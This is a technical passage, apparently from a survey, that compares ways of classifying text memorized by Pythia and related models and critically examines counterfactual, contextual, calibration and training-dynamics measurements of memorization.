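The 2024 and 2025 schemes differ in several ways, but two intermediate schemes in the benchmark make it possible to look at the changes one at a time:

| Change | Categories of memorized text | Minimum F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: the 2024 scheme | Recite[5], Reconstruct, Others | 64.7% |
| Check for templates before counting copies | Reconstruct, Recite[5], Others | 65.2% |
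| Stop dividing texts by number of copies | Reconstruct, Others | 87.7% |
| Add the ROUGE conditions | Guess, Others | 89.0% |

Dropping the division by duplicate count accounts for 22.5 of the 24.3 points gained. The ROUGE conditions add 1.3, and moving the template check to the front adds 0.5, which could be due to chance.

Part of the 22.5 points comes from having fewer categories. Merging two categories always removes some errors, because confusing one with the other no longer counts as a mistake. The confusion matrix for the 2024 scheme shows roughly how large this effect is. Merging Recite and Recollect in the existing predictions, without training new CNNs, gives F1 scores of 87.5 percent for Non-memorized, 84.6 percent for Reconstruct and 86.1 percent for the merged category, so the minimum rises from 64.7 to 84.6 percent. This is only a rough check, since the merged category has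 twice as many texts as each of the others. The CNNs' predictions already separated the three broader groups well, and the 2024 scheme's low score came from dividing Recite from Recollect.

Merging Reconstruct and Recollect instead would raise the lowest F1 score to 81.6 percent, which is the score for Recite. Comparing three-category and four-category schemes therefore shows that some division between categories is hard to detect, but exaggerates how much better the remaining categories are.

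Comparing schemes with the same number of categories avoids this problem. When memorized texts are split into two categories, splitting them with the template detector gives a minimum F1 of 87.7 percent, and splitting them at six copies gives 80.8 percent. Predictability therefore fits the attention weights better than duplication does, but by about seven points rather than 24. The split at six copies also scores far above the 33.3 percent expected from random guessing, so attention maps contain information about how common a text is.

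This information becomes harder to detect as the duplicate-count threshold rises. The minimum F1 falls from 80.8 percent for Recite[5] to 76.5 percent for Recite[50] and 69.4 percent for Recite[1000]. But moving the threshold changes the mix of texts on both sides, so the decline doesn't show at which duplicate count the attention maps change most.

Separating source code from all other text gives a minimum F1 of 75.6 percent, which is worse than dividing texts at six copies. Some code repeats in ways that produce slanting lines in the attention maps, but other code doesn't, and prose can contain lists and refrains. Repetition or counting in a passage appears to affect the maps more than whether the passage is code.

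Dentan and colleagues kept Recall as one category because they observed no distinct subgroups within it. The benchmark includes schemes that divide it by duplicate count. Splitting the texts outside Guess at six copies lowers the minimum F1 from 89.0 to 69.1 percent, and splitting them at 50 or 1,000 copies lowers it to 64.5 or 61.5 percent, respectively. After correcting for the number of categories, the split at six copies still scores only about 59 percent, compared with 84 percent for Guess and Recall. These results support keeping Recall whole if the aim is a high minimum F1, but they don't rule out subgroups based on something other than the number of copies.

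### Guess or plain Reconstruct?

Guess and Recall beat the simpler division into Reconstruct and Others by 1.3 points on minimum F1, but the simpler division has a higher mean F1, 90.7 percent compared with 89.9 percent.

Dentan and colleagues also report the lowest recall and the lowest precision within each scheme, which help explain the difference. With the plain Reconstruct rule, the CNNs find only 83.4 percent of the texts in the category they recognize least often. With the ROUGE conditions, this figure rises to 88.8 percent. That category is probably Others, because it contains texts such as the build file, which look like templates in the attention maps but fail the detector's strict rules. The ROUGE conditions move many of these texts into Guess. This makes Guess less uniform than Reconstruct was, and the lowest precision falls from 89.9 to 87.6 percent.

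The better scheme therefore depends on the purpose. Someone who wants every category to be reasonably distinct would choose Guess and Recall, as Dentan and colleagues did. But the simpler scheme makes slightly fewer errors overall and doesn't need ROUGE thresholds. Because the scores are so close, the benchmark supports dividing texts by predictability much more strongly than it supports this definition of Guess.

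### Do the results hold at different model sizes?

The main results combine three sizes of Pythia. Dentan and colleagues also ranked the schemes for each size separately, and Guess and Recall came first every time. The minimum F1 scores were:

| Categories of memorized text | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect | 66.2% | 64.4% | 63.4% |
| Recite[5], Others | 81.9% | 80.4% | 80.0% |
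| Reconstruct, Others | 88.1% | 87.6% | 87.5% |
| Guess, Recall | 88.4% | 88.9% | 89.2% |

The large differences hold at every model size. The 2024 scheme scores more than 20 points below the two best schemes, and splitting by predictability scores at least six points higher than splitting at six copies.

Guess's lead over plain Reconstruct is less secure. It is 1.7 points for the 12B model, 1.3 for the 6.9B model and 0.3 for the 2.8B model. For the 2.8B model, two identical schemes with different names differed by as much as 2.9 points. Reconstruct, the simpler scheme, also has the higher mean F1 at all three sizes. Among schemes with four categories, the overall winner (Recollect[50], Code and Others) comes first only for the 2.8B model.

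Dentan and colleagues call the agreement between model sizes an incomplete but encouraging sign that the findings generalize. But the three models share a design and training data, so their agreement is weak evidence about other model families.

### Recall is not defined by duplication

The paper's abstract describes Recall texts as memorized "due to high duplication in the training set", but the definition of Recall has no condition about the number of copies. A heavily duplicated list of numbers, for example, belongs to Guess.

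The abstract also conflicts with the paper's own argument. Dentan and colleagues conclude from the benchmark that duplication is necessary for verbatim memorization, but that a high duplication rate does not change the nature of that memorization. If so, high duplication can't distinguish Recall from the other categories.

However, the phrase probably describes the typical Recall text accurately. Recite contains about six times as many of Pythia 12B's memorized texts as Recollect. If the conditions for Guess remove similar shares of texts from both categories, about one Recall text in seven has five copies or fewer.

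This also affects how much we can learn from the scores about rare texts. In the 2024 scheme, Recollect makes up a quarter of the test. In the 2025 scheme, Recall makes up a third, and if one in seven of its texts is rare, rare Recall texts are only about 5 percent of the test. The CNNs could misclassify half of them and still recognize 88.8 percent of Recall texts, provided they were right about 95 percent of the common ones. Dentan and colleagues don't score the rare texts in Recall separately, so the CNNs could have reached 89.0 percent while misclassifying many of the texts that caused trouble in the 2024 scheme.

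## How can a guess be told apart from a memory?

The rule for Guess depends only on a text's wording, not on how the model produced it. A second model trained the same way but without that text would give more direct evidence. If the second model also produces the suffix, the first model didn't need to memorize it.

### Training with and without a text

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this comparison into a measure:

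mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x)] − E[M(A(S′), x)]

Here x is a text, S is a random subset of the training data that includes x, and S′ is one that doesn't. A is the training procedure, so A(S) is the model trained on S. M measures how well a model does on x. Zhang and colleagues used the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly when given the true preceding tokens. E is the average over many random subsets and training runs.

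The following accuracies are invented, with three models in each group:

| | Trained with the text | Trained without it | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The numbers from 181 to 202 | 1.00, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.98, 1.00, 0.96 | 0.01 |
| A local newspaper's paragraph on a council vote | 0.93, 0.97, 0.95 | 0.40, 0.45, 0.41 | 0.53 |

The models learn to count from other texts, so this list adds almost nothing. A model trained without the newspaper paragraph can still predict the grammar and some stock phrases, but it gets the names and the vote tally wrong.

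For each of three text collections, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models with about 112 million parameters each. Each model trained on a random quarter of the collection's roughly 2.1 million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from that of about 300, so the researchers could score every document in a collection using the same 400 models.

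Texts in unusual formats scored highest, such as an announcement entirely in capital letters (0.65). A news report about a school suspension scored 0.28, and two almost identical notices about stock options scored about 0.04. The most difficult texts also scored low, because even the models trained on them predicted them badly. So a low score indicates an easily guessed text only if the models predicted that text well.

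### One copy or every copy?

The stock-option notices scored low because many similar notices remained in the training data. The measure removes one document at a time. If a text has c copies in different documents, a model trained on a random quarter of the data without one of them still has at least one other copy with a probability of

1 − 0.75ᶜ⁻¹

This is about 58 percent for the passage from Luke, which has four copies. It is 76 percent at six copies, the cut-off for Recite, and practically 100 percent for the Germanwings commentary, which has 783. The commentary would therefore score near zero, although no model could infer its exact wording.

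Zhang and colleagues wanted this effect because they were looking for rare details rather than common text. Among roughly 38,000 news documents with at least one near-duplicate, the score correlated at −0.39 with the number of near-duplicates. But a test meant to separate guesses from memories should remove all copies of a text at once, which researchers could do by assigning identical texts to the random subsets as a group.

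That would not reduce the amount of training the test requires. Training just two models, one with the text and one without, doesn't work because random differences between training runs are larger than the effect of a single text. Zhang and colleagues found that the ranking of texts became fairly stable at about 96 models. If each model trains on a quarter of the data, 96 models require as much training as 24 full runs. Few groups could afford this for a model the size of Pythia 12B.

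Scores from small models aren't a safe replacement. Zhang and colleagues trained for 60 passes over their data, while the Pythia models trained on the deduplicated Pile for only about one and a half.

### What context alone makes predictable

*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) uses a thought experiment in which two people learn a German paragraph by heart, one who speaks German and one who speaks only English. Both can recite it, but the English speaker has to memorize more, because the German speaker could have predicted many of the words.

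Their measure, contextual memorization, compares the model with the best it could have done without the text. It uses the loss, which is low when the model gives the correct tokens high probability. If L is the loss of the model trained on the text and L* is the lowest loss reached at any point in a training run without it, the score is

(L* − L) / L*

or zero if L is higher than L*. Their version of counterfactual memorization uses the same formula but replaces L* with the loss of the other model at the same point in training.

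Here is an example with invented losses:

| | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss without the text | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Loss with the text | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Counterfactual score | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Contextual score | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

At epoch 2, training on the text has already helped, so the counterfactual score is positive. But the model trained without the text reaches a loss of 0.8 one epoch later, just by learning more of the language. The contextual score stays at zero until the model trained on the text gets its loss below 0.8. The contextual score can never be higher than the counterfactual score.

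Ghosh and colleagues tested the measures mainly on artificial languages, whose grammar rules generate strings of symbols. They trained the openly available model Mistral 7B with and without all copies of three strings. If a string counts as memorized once its loss falls below 0.2, the model memorized the most common string at epoch 6, the next at epoch 10 and the rarest at epoch 12. The counterfactual and contextual measures gave the reverse order. A common string shares more of its grammar rules with other strings, so the model can learn to predict it well without training on it.

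From this and similar experiments, they conclude that how often a string occurs is not strongly related to whether a model memorizes it. This may not hold for duplicated web text. In their languages, a string is common because it follows the most common rules, whereas a software license is common because people copied it. The license's wording may be no easier to predict than that of a license used only once.

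### Comparing with a model trained on other data

Because retraining takes so much compute, researchers have looked for tests that need less. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026), for example, restates Zhang and colleagues' definition and proposes a more efficient metric.

Ghosh and colleagues used OLMo-1B in place of the missing model. OLMo-1B is similar in size to Pythia 1B but has different training data, a collection called Dolma. They gave it 10,000 texts that Pythia 1B had memorized. OLMo-1B got at least 90 percent of the tokens right for 52.4 percent of the texts, and it was at least as accurate as Pythia for 38.5 percent. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that these texts are predictable from context.

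However, both collections contain a lot of web text, so the two models may have memorized the same passages. In one published example, both models perfectly reproduced a line of web code containing a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that looks random. Such a string can't be predicted from context, so OLMo must have trained on a copy. Both models also perfectly reproduced a passage from an old translation of the Acts of the Apostles. The comparison therefore gives only an upper limit on how many of these texts the models could have guessed. If OLMo is otherwise just as capable, its failure on a text can show that the other model memorized it, but its success doesn't show that the other model guessed.

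Inventing the texts avoids this problem. The documents in *FictionalQA* describe made-up events in the style of news articles, blog posts and other web pages. Before training on them, models completed almost none of the passages exactly. After repeated training, they completed many of them exactly, but almost none from similar documents that the researchers had kept out of training. This is close to a direct test of memorization, but it works only for texts that researchers add themselves, so it can't show how a model that has already been trained came to reproduce a passage from the Pile.

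### Calibrating on texts outside the training data

Instead of comparing two models, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compare a text with similar unseen texts. For texts sampled from a larger population, their test has five steps:

1. Choose the texts to test and N control texts that are similar but known to be outside the training data.
2. Give every text a score with the same procedure, such as the probability that the model produces the exact suffix from the prefix.
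3. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate α before looking at the scores.
4. Rank the control scores from highest to lowest. The threshold is the score in position K, where K is α(N + 1) rounded down.
5. Claim that the model memorized a text only if its score is above the threshold.

With 999 controls and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, K is 10, so a text has to score higher than the tenth-highest-scoring control. If the controls are comparable to it, an unseen text is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of landing in the top ten is 1 percent.

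The tested Wikipedia passages came from entries dated 2021 to 2023, and the 5,000 controls came from entries dated 2024, after OLMo 2's training cutoff. For ten-token suffixes, the threshold was a probability of 0.95, because the model could also predict many short suffixes it had never seen. For 50-token suffixes, the threshold was below 1 in 100,000. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues then subtracted the false-positive rate from the share of tested texts above the threshold. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1 percent, this left 1.06 percent of texts as memorized with short suffixes and 2.64 percent with long ones. The model reproduces far more of the short suffixes, but reproducing a short suffix is weaker evidence of memorization.

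The controls also identify prompts that would produce almost any text. When Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues asked a chat version of OLMo 2 to repeat a passage, it repeated passages it had seen in training and unseen passages equally often. They also tried an earlier method that searches for a prompt shorter than the target text. The method found a prompt that made Llama 2 produce a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it also found one for a statement a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

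A single book is not a sample from a population, so the researchers set the threshold with a later book by the same author, as they did for *The Da Vinci Code*. For *The Hunger Games*, they used *Sunrise on the Reaping*, but removed its quotation from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" because it would have raised the threshold. By this standard, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had memorized passages covering 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 percent of *We Were Eight Years in Power*. In a fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, only one passage exceeded the threshold.

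The test limits the false-positive rate across a whole population of texts but doesn't identify which texts the model guessed. Suppose one Wikipedia passage in a thousand is a numbered list that any good model can continue. All of these lists could score above the threshold without pushing the false-positive rate past a limit of 1 percent. Similar lists in the training data would then count as memorized, even though the model could have guessed them. Subtracting the false positives corrects the total but doesn't show which texts to remove from it. To decide whether a model guessed a particular list, researchers would need other lists of the same kind as controls. The threshold would then be close to 1, and the test couldn't show whether the model had memorized the list.

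### Where the tests disagree

The overlap rule and the counterfactual tests have different ideas of a guess. For the overlap rule, the suffix has to resemble the prefix. For a counterfactual test, the model has to be able to produce the suffix without training on that text, whether it uses the prefix or knowledge from elsewhere. The table gives the results one would expect for several texts, three of them invented:

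| Text | Overlap rule | Without one copy | Without any copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers from 181 to 202, two copies | Guess | Guess | Guess |
| Staff directory with a fixed layout, one copy (invented) | Guess | Memory | Memory |
| Chemical elements in order of atomic number (invented) | Recall | Guess | Guess |
| Paragraph on a council vote, one copy (invented) | Recall | Memory | Memory |
| Germanwings commentary, 783 copies | Recall | Looks like a guess | Memory |

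In the staff directory, the prefix might be "Name Anna Kerr, department of physics, office phone 555 0142" and the suffix "Name Paul Lind, department of physics, office phone 555 0968". Seven of the ten words recur in the same order, so ROUGE-L is 0.7 and the text falls in the Guess category. But the model can't infer the second name and number from the first.

The result of a counterfactual test also depends on how it measures performance. If each word is one token and the model can predict the seven repeated words from the layout, training on the directory raises its per-token accuracy from 0.7 to 1, which gives a score of only 0.3. If the test measures whether the model reproduces the whole suffix exactly, the score is 1. Exact reproduction is the better measure for studying 32-extractable texts, because a single unpredictable token is enough to prevent a correct guess.

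The build file that Dentan and colleagues publish as an example of Guess is less clear. The next component in the list is called "core", which is a common name but doesn't appear in the prefix. A model that had never trained on the file might or might not guess it.

The list of elements has the opposite problem. It contains no repeated words and no numbers that count up, so the overlap rule puts it in Recall. Yet many other texts give the elements in the same order. The model has memorized the order, but it could have done so without this particular text.

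In 2024, *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* described the relation between counterfactual memorization and other types of memorization as unexplored. Dentan and colleagues later assigned texts to Guess and Recall by their wording, but they did not train models with and without those texts. The OLMo comparison by Ghosh and colleagues uses texts from the same Pythia list but doesn't report results for the two categories. So the 89 percent score for Guess and Recall measures how well attention weights match the overlap rule, and it is still unclear how many texts in Guess the model could have produced without training on them.

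### What depends on the distinction

The number of texts counted as memorized can depend heavily on how guesses are identified. For Pythia 1B, the template detector puts 4.8 percent of the memorized texts in Reconstruct. If every text that OLMo reproduces at least as accurately as Pythia does also counts as a guess, the share rises to 38.5 percent. Requiring only 90 percent accuracy from OLMo raises it to 52.4 percent. The true share is probably somewhere in between, because the detector misses many patterns and OLMo has memorized some of the same texts.

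Prashanth and colleagues note that research on copyright, privacy and generalization requires different and sometimes contradictory ideas of memorization. They add that a model can perfectly reproduce a text that follows a template even if the text was never in its training data, so such an output is not evidence that the developer used the text.

Ghosh and colleagues argue that tests based on reproduction overstate the privacy risk, because most of the text these tests find is either predictable or widely available. They report that their representative examples contain no sensitive personal information. One includes a developer's name and email address, but these come from a license notice, where he presumably put them himself. They add that the tests are also less likely to find sensitive details, because such details are rare and hard to predict.

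Discarding the whole Guess category before looking for private data would be risky. Directories, patient lists and customer records often have a fixed layout, so the overlap rule could classify them as guesses even when the model has memorized every name and number. A test that removes only one copy of a record would find rare records, but it would miss an address that appears on hundreds of pages.

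Copyright cases need a different test from the counterfactual score, because a famous passage may appear on thousands of websites, and removing one copy would hardly change the model's output. The passage's score would be close to zero even if the model could recite it perfectly. Calibration on unseen books avoids this problem, because the other copies don't raise the threshold. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues note that lawsuits now often cite research on extraction, and that the claims sometimes go further than the evidence. A match of only ten tokens, for example, is a weak basis for such a claim.

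## Is text memorized after a few exposures a separate kind?

Prashanth and colleagues created the Recollect category for texts that models seem to memorize after very few exposures. Dentan and colleagues argue that this memorization may be an illusion. In September 2026, Eichin and colleagues reported that rare memorized texts behave differently from common ones during training, which suggests that the category is real.

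The two groups partly address different questions. If models can't memorize a text from a few exposures, Recollect contains only texts with hidden copies or predictable wording. But a model could learn rare texts in an unusual way and still reproduce them with the same attention patterns it uses for other texts.

### What misclassified attention maps can show

Dentan and colleagues take the CNNs' many errors on Recollect as evidence that it is not a distinct form of memorization, and suggest moving each of its texts to Recite or Reconstruct, whichever its attention map resembles more. They also note that the two best schemes in their benchmark ignore the duplicate count. In their view, the attention weights of a random planted string don't differ meaningfully from those of a software license with 50 or 1,000 copies. This comparison is an extrapolation, because they didn't plant any strings.

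The CNNs recognized 66.7 percent of Recollect texts, which is better than this conclusion implies. The scheme that first removes Guess texts and then splits the rest at six copies is a cleaner test. Its minimum F1 was 69.1 percent. If rare and common texts had indistinguishable attention maps, the CNNs could only divide them at random, and the minimum F1 could not exceed 50 percent.

The scheme that splits memorized text only by duplicate count reached 80.8 percent. Templates may have helped, because about 18 percent of Pythia 12B's memorized texts with five or fewer copies belong to Reconstruct, and their slanting lines are easy to recognize. A rough calculation shows how much they could contribute. Suppose that a share s of the rare texts has a visible template, that no common text has one, and that nothing else distinguishes the two groups. The best a classifier can do is to label every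 template as rare and divide the remaining texts at random. With the best proportions, both categories then have an F1 score of

1 / (2 − s)

For s = 0.18, this is 55 percent. To reach 80.8 percent, about 76 percent of the rare texts would need a visible template. The detector misses many templates, but probably not that many, so the maps must also differ in some other way. That difference could still come from the type of text, since licenses and other boilerplate have their own layout, and line breaks alone produce vertical bars.

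The scores also can't show how many exposures a model needs to memorize a text. If a CNN mistakes the attention map of a text that appears twice in the corpus for that of a common text, the text still appears only twice. Dentan and colleagues rely on two earlier studies for the number of exposures needed.

### Rare texts that only seem memorized

Huang and colleagues looked for texts that a model had memorized after a single exposure. They drew a million 128-token sequences from the deduplicated Pile. For about 9,000 of them, Pythia 6.9B could reproduce at least 32 tokens in a row from a prompt of at most 32 tokens. They then took a 16-token piece from each of 2,500 of these sequences and counted how often it occurred in about a tenth of the training data.

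For 94 percent of the memorized texts, the piece occurred at least once in every five million training sequences, or about 20 times in the whole corpus. The researchers read the other 6 percent, roughly 150 texts, and sorted all of them into four patterns:

| Pattern | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | Java code that defines a "get" method and then the matching "set" method, with the name already in the prompt |
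| Variation | 21% | Verses from a psalm, which also occur with other spacing, punctuation or wording |
| Induction | 17% | A list of font files with numbers that count up |
| Composition | 8% | Medical abbreviations followed by their full names, in an order that the prompt establishes |

Only the second pattern involves hidden copies. In the other three, the model can work out much of the text from the prompt and common phrases. Huang and colleagues also tested their published examples, which occur once or twice in the corpus, on a snapshot of the model saved before it trained on those texts. The snapshot could already produce the texts or close variants.

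This is the best evidence against one-shot memorization in Pythia, but Huang and colleagues define "rare" differently from Recollect. Their limit is about 20 occurrences of a 16-token sequence, while Recollect's is five occurrences of a 32-token sequence. In Prashanth and colleagues' counts for the same model, about 16 percent of memorized texts have five or fewer copies, yet only 6 percent fall below Huang and colleagues' much higher limit. The two samples aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that many Recollect texts contain shorter passages that are fairly common.

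A small number of real cases could exist even though none turned up among the 150 texts. If 2 percent of such texts were real cases, a sample of 150 would contain none about one time in 20. In the list of roughly 1.7 million memorized texts for Pythia 6.9B, that would be about 2,000 texts. They would matter for privacy even if they hardly affected the averages.

### Planting new texts in the training data

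Researchers can avoid the problem of hidden copies by adding texts that the corpus doesn't contain. Huang and colleagues collected passages from after the Pile's cutoff date and checked that none shared more than 50 consecutive characters with the Pile. They continued training Pythia from a late snapshot, put one passage into the first batch, and tested every 10 steps how many tokens of the passage the model could reproduce.

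With 128 sequences in each batch, Pythia 6.9B reproduced at most 12 tokens on average after this single exposure, with a spread of 3.7. It reached this peak 25 to 100 steps later. When the passages' tokens were shuffled, the peak was about 5 tokens. Larger batches reduced the effect, and Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024 much longer sequences. The researchers also set the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, to about twice its original value. Real training should therefore produce even less memorization from one exposure, and 12 tokens is far below the 32 needed for extraction.

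However, the experiment covers one exposure, while a Recollect text with five copies had about seven exposures on average, a number Huang and colleagues did not test. In their other experiments, Pythia 2.8B memorized longer passages after 20 exposures than the 160-million-parameter model did after 40, and later snapshots of both models memorized more than earlier ones. Models seem to need fewer exposures as they improve, which fits the rapid growth of Recollect with model size. Models much larger than 6.9 billion parameters may need fewer still.

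Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, planted texts to give authors a way to prove that a developer had trained on their books. They generated artificial sequences, inserted each into one book between 1 and 1,000 times, and had the books included in the training data of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Training went through the books twice, so each sequence had twice as many exposures as copies.

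The detection test divides CroissantLLM's loss on a sequence by the loss of another model that had not trained on it. A low ratio suggests that CroissantLLM had trained on the sequence. The reported AUC is the probability that a planted sequence has a lower ratio than a similar sequence left out of training. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Length of the sequence | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
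|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 50 tokens | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 100 tokens | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Even 100 copies of a 50-token sequence had almost no detectable effect on the model. Meeus and colleagues suspected that the artificial text was too odd for the model to learn from, so they also repeated real excerpts from the books. For 50-token excerpts repeated 100 times, the AUC was 0.49, which is about chance.

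Dentan and colleagues cite this study to support the claim that random planted strings need at least a few dozen copies to be memorized. The results don't establish that threshold, because Meeus and colleagues measured whether they could detect a sequence, not whether the model could reproduce it, and they tested nothing between 10 and 100 copies. Still, a model that could reproduce these sequences would have a very low loss on them, so an AUC close to 0.5 makes widespread verbatim memorization unlikely. The result may not apply to Pythia, because CroissantLLM trained on about ten times as much text, with far more other material between exposures.

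In one of the two planting studies, Meeus and colleagues could detect unpredictable text more easily. With 1,000 copies of a 100-token sequence, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable sequences to about 0.8 for the least predictable. In the other, Huang and colleagues found that models usually memorized shuffled text less well, even though its perplexity fell faster during training. Both results can hold because unpredictable text leaves the model more room to improve its predictions, which makes the text easier to detect, but the model has to learn more of its tokens before it can reproduce the whole passage.

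### How much of a memorized text does the model store?

A model may need fewer exposures to memorize predictable wording, because it doesn't have to memorize every token. Huang and colleagues tested this with 50 planted sequences in the 160-million-parameter model. While the model was producing a memorized suffix, they replaced the vector of one prefix token at one layer with a vector from an unrelated text. If the model then produced a different token, the original token depended on that part of the prefix. They repeated this for every prefix token and every layer.

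Many suffix tokens stayed the same under every replacement, especially later in the suffix. These tokens often depended on nearby grammar instead; for example, a closing parenthesis depended on the opening one, and an object on its verb. No part of the prefix determined the whole passage. Pythia 6.9B showed similar patterns on texts it had memorized during its original training.

They also compared the small model with a twin trained the same way but without the planted sequences. The twin predicted about a quarter of the memorized tokens correctly. For most of the others, copying the internal vectors of the small model's final layer into the twin made it produce the next memorized token. Copying only the input to a single attention or MLP layer, and letting the twin's own layer process it, often worked too. In most layers, this succeeded more than half as often as copying the layer's output.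 The planted text had therefore changed many of these layers only slightly.

This evidence favors a gradual transition between guessing and remembering. A model may need many exposures to memorize a random string, fewer for ordinary prose, and almost none for a passage with only one or two surprising words. But the experiments with the small model used heavily repeated texts and did not compare them with rare ones, so they don't show whether the mixture of stored and predicted tokens differs between Recite and Recollect.

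### Measuring how training strengthens and weakens a memory

The strongest case for a separate kind comes from what happens during training. Each training step changes the parameters to reduce the loss on a batch of texts, and this also changes the loss on texts outside the batch. Eichin and colleagues divide the change for a given text x into contributions from different sources. A source can be a text in the batch or weight decay, a routine step that shrinks the parameters slightly. The contribution of one source is

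I = −‖Φ‖ × ‖u‖ × cos(Φ, u)

Φ is the gradient of the loss on x, averaged over the step, and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The vector u is what the source causes training to subtract from the parameters. Double bars denote a vector's length. The cosine, which Eichin and colleagues call alignment, is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Because training subtracts u, positive alignment lowers the loss on x and negative alignment raises it.

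Self alignment is the alignment of x with the step that x itself causes. It is usually below 1 because AdamW, the optimizer used for Pythia, divides each parameter's gradient by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. Suppose a model has two parameters and Φ is (4, 1). If the typical gradient sizes are 8 and 0.5, division gives (0.5, 2), and the self alignment is

(4 × 0.5 + 1 × 2) / (4.12 × 2.06) = 0.47

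With a learning rate of 0.01, u is (0.005, 0.02), and the loss on x falls by about 0.04. If another text then contributes (−0.01, 0.005), its alignment with x is −0.76, and the loss on x rises by about 0.035, which cancels most of the earlier drop.

Pythia 1B showed clear differences between the groups:

| Group | Self alignment | Alignment with other training data |
|---|---|---|
| Recited | 0.3 to 0.4 | Negative from step 256, and falling until the end |
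| Recollected | About 0.25 | Near zero for most of training |
| Unmemorized, rare or common | About 0.18 | Near zero for most of training |

Eichin and colleagues conclude that other training data keeps overwriting recited texts, so the model needs many copies to restore them. Recollected texts seem to depend on directions in the parameters that other data hardly affects, so a few exposures are enough. Other data also hardly affects the common but unmemorized texts, which supports this conclusion by showing that not every duplicated text is overwritten.

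The team also tested whether these measurements help predict which texts the model will have memorized by the end of training. At step 10,000, a simple classifier using only the loss was right for 84.4 percent of texts in Pythia 1B. Adding alignment and the other measurements raised this to 90.6 percent. For Pythia 6.9B, accuracy rose from 77.3 to 88.3 percent. The measurements therefore help predict memorization, but this test did not check whether they can distinguish recited texts from recollected ones.

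### Is the difference one of kind or degree?

The groups fall on one scale of self alignment, with recollected texts between unmemorized and recited ones. In their alignment with other data, recollected texts resemble unmemorized texts, and only recited texts differ.

Even that exception could arise without a second way of memorizing. When the loss on a text has levelled off, the reductions from its own copies and the increases from the rest of training must roughly cancel. If each exposure lowers the loss by 0.04, the rest of training must raise it by 20 in total for a text seen 500 times, but by only 0.08 for a text seen twice over the same stretch. The overwriting would then be 250 times as strong for the common text, although the model learned both in the same way. The common unmemorized texts would fit this account if they had far fewer copies than the recited ones, which is possible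 because both groups are drawn from all texts with more than five copies.

The timing raises a further doubt. In Pythia 1B, the loss on recollected texts fell below the loss on unmemorized texts by about step 1,000, when the model had processed about 2 billion tokens, or 1 percent of the deduplicated Pile. If copies are spread evenly, a text with five copies had only about a 5 percent chance of having appeared by then, so for most of these texts the early advantage can't come from memorization. Those texts must have been easier to predict from the start, or the model must have learned from similar texts. Either explanation fits the earlier finding that snapshots from before a rare text's first appearance could already produce it or something close.

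The measurements also have limits. EleutherAI didn't release the optimizer's internal state, so Eichin and colleagues simulated one training step for each snapshot. They added the sampled texts to a batch from the end of the training data, estimated the typical gradient sizes and left out the optimizer's momentum, which carries over part of earlier steps. Their figures therefore estimate how an exposure would have changed the model and don't measure the effect of the actual exposures. With only 32 texts in each group, a few unusual ones could shift an average noticeably.

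### Lower layers and a shared attention head

The same formula can be applied to parts of a model. In Pythia 1B, both kinds of memorized text had their highest self alignment and sensitivity in the lower layers. MLP layers contributed more to self alignment than other types of layer did, and their contribution was about twice as large as for unmemorized texts. Recited texts were overwritten mostly in layers 0 to 3, where weight decay also contributed to forgetting. For recollected texts, the effect of weight decay approached zero in the second half of training. These forgetting effects were weaker in larger models, and in the largest, weight decay slightly helped retention on average.

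Eichin and colleagues then set the parameters that had contributed most to memorization to zero. In Pythia 1B, doing this to about one parameter in 50,000 stopped the model from reproducing the memorized texts and changed the loss on unmemorized texts by less than 0.1. They had selected these parameters using the combined results for recited and recollected texts, so the experiment doesn't show whether recitation and recollection depend on different parameters.

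In Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters, removing a single attention head could eliminate most memorization. In one case, switching off head 0 in layer 0 left only 5 of the 32 recited texts and 1 of the 32 recollected texts extractable. The loss on unmemorized texts rose by about 0.25, or about 28 percent higher perplexity, so the head also matters for other text. The same search found no such head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more.

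At least in the smaller models, then, rare and common texts depend on the same head. The difference between 5 and 1 is too small to suggest otherwise, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about one in five comparisons.

### Learned differently, reproduced alike

The two sides conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Dentan and colleagues used CNNs to study attention weights in finished models, but did not apply them to MLP layers. Eichin and colleagues studied changes to all the parameters during training and found the strongest self alignment in MLP layers. A model could store rare and common texts through different changes to its MLP layers and still use the same attention patterns to reproduce them.

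Huang and colleagues kept a model's attention heads fixed while it trained on planted sequences, and it still memorized some of them. New memories therefore don't require new attention patterns. If rare texts do form a separate kind, attention maps might be the wrong place to look for it.

The disagreement is over whether a few exposures are enough. The training results can't settle this, because Eichin and colleagues also define rare texts by counting exact copies. Some texts in their recollected group may have appeared many more times in the training data with slightly different wording.

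### If near-copies count as exposures

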